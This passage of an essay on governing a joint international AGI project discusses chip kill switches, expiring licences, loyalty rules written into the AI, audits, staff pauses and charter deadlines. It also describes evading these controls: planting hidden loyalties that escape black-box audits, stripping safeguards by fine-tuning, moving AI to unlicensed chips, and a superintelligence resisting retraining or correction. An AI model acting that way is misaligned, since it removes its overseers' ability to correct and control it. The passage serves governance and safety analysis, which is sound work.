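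Petrie designed the circuits mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and considers defending against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession a more ambitious goal. The chips also don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such controls need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034, and AGI could easily arrive first.

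*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists who should hold such a switch as an open research question, along with how to prevent hackers or a misaligned AI from using it to turn off everyone else's AI.

Forethought suspects that the United States would reject switches that let foreigners turn off all the machines. It mentions Lukas Finnveden's alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier to accept but much weaker. If the allies destroyed half the chips, the United States would still have the other half and perhaps the weights. Better algorithms would make up for the loss in about four to eight months at the rates of progress discussed earlier, threefold to tenfold a year.

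Licences that expire could still constrain whoever built superintelligence, because even a superintelligence needs chips. But the licence holder would have until the current licence ran out to find a way round the restriction. It could move the AI to older chips without the licensing circuits, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, or threaten the governments that had refused to sign a new licence. Shorter licences would leave less time for this but cause more accidental shutdowns.

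### Rules inside the AI

If the AI followed the treaty's rule against loyalty to any single country or person, it would refuse a president's order to help with a coup.

An AI that follows the rule against serving any single country might still obey the project, and the United States would control the project's ordinary decisions. The specification would therefore have to set out which orders need the founders' agreement and how the AI can check that they gave it. For instance, the AI could refuse military work unless the order carried digital signatures from six founders.

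Someone with the weights might also remove the rule. Gekker and colleagues report that developers can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few training examples and keep its abilities. A more careful plotter could hide a loyalty in the model before the project adopted it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind, which auditors can miss if they see only a model's answers.

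Unlike the other limits, a specification could become harder to break as the AI became more capable. A superintelligence that really wouldn't serve one person might recognise tricks, protect itself from retraining and warn the other founders. But it might also resist the founders' attempts to correct a serious mistake in the specification. An AI that allowed corrections would be safer in that respect, but also easier for a usurper to change. Requiring six founders to approve any correction would be a reasonable compromise, provided nobody already had an unprotected copy of the AI.

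### Audits and pauses

Auditors might discover a hidden loyalty or a stolen copy in time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team and a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks don't assess their own work. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject the main steps in development.

The engineers would have to show the board why going ahead was safe both before and after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. They would have to do so again before the project used the model for its own research, and before it gave the model access to new systems or more computing power. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority. Forethought's list of major decisions would be much stronger if it included all these steps. Hastings-Woodhouse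 admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The request would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the pause within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. This would limit the damage a saboteur could do by raising false alarms, though a stricter project might let junior staff request a pause but not order one.

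Staff who disagreed with their managers could have a representative take the dispute to an independent panel, so that they could remain anonymous. There would also be an emergency channel to the country's leaders. The American government set up a similar channel for urgent intelligence in 1959, and within a year it had cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

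In a joint project, all nine governments should receive these warnings at the same time, and the board shouldn't owe its authority to Congress alone. The governments could also station their own inspectors at each data centre. Gekker and colleagues mention a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. But they say that reliable tools for detecting many attacks on AI don't exist yet.

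Audits would do little to stop someone who already had superintelligence and no longer cared what the auditors reported. They would also become less effective before then if AI took over the research, because fewer engineers would be around to notice something wrong and refuse to continue.

### A charter that expires

Forethought would make the founding treaty temporary because it thinks people will design a better permanent arrangement with more time and the help of advanced AI. The deadline for agreeing on that arrangement would be five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived.

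This deadline might come too late. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project could decide what happened to the rest of the world, and, in Forethought's words, giving power back "would be the project's choice". A better deadline might be when AI begins to do most of the research, though that is hard to measure.

The treaty also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every proposal. To give it a reason to negotiate, the founders could agree in advance that its share of the votes would fall to 40% if the members reached no agreement by the deadline. This was the cap in the original Intelsat's permanent agreement.

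*The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that rules for controlling hardware expire unless governments renew them. A joint project could combine this with Petrie's circuits, so that no new licences were valid after the charter's last day. The machines would then turn off, whereas an ordinary expiry clause would only end the legal right to use them. Under the draft treaty, members with two-thirds of the votes could still postpone the expiry, unless the founders made the expiry clause harder to amend than the rest.

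### Leaving the products to companies

A joint project could also limit itself to training and testing models and let several companies compete to adapt and sell them, as Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought suggest for a single Western project. This would stop the project from charging customers monopoly prices.

However, the project would have to do some of the adapting itself, because its engineers can't test what a model might do without giving it some of the skills it would have as a product. They would probably also want AI agents to help with their research. A project limited to training would therefore have the most dangerous systems before anyone else, and could use them for other purposes without building anything new.

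Competition among the sellers wouldn't prevent this, since they would all depend on the same supplier. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no plan whose checks and balances seem close to strong enough.

Giving companies the weights would be a firmer safeguard than selling them access, because the project couldn't take the weights back. The project could follow Forethought's rule for separate developers and sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, the companies would be about a year behind. If it grew 100,000-fold a year, as Forethought imagines for an intelligence explosion, they would be about ten weeks behind, but only while the project kept delivering new weights.

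A project that planned to seize power would stop delivering copies of the weights to the companies. The companies would notice, and their own experts and strong AI could help the founders decide whether to withhold the next licence. But each company with a copy would be another target for thieves, and a stolen copy could restart the race that the project was meant to end.
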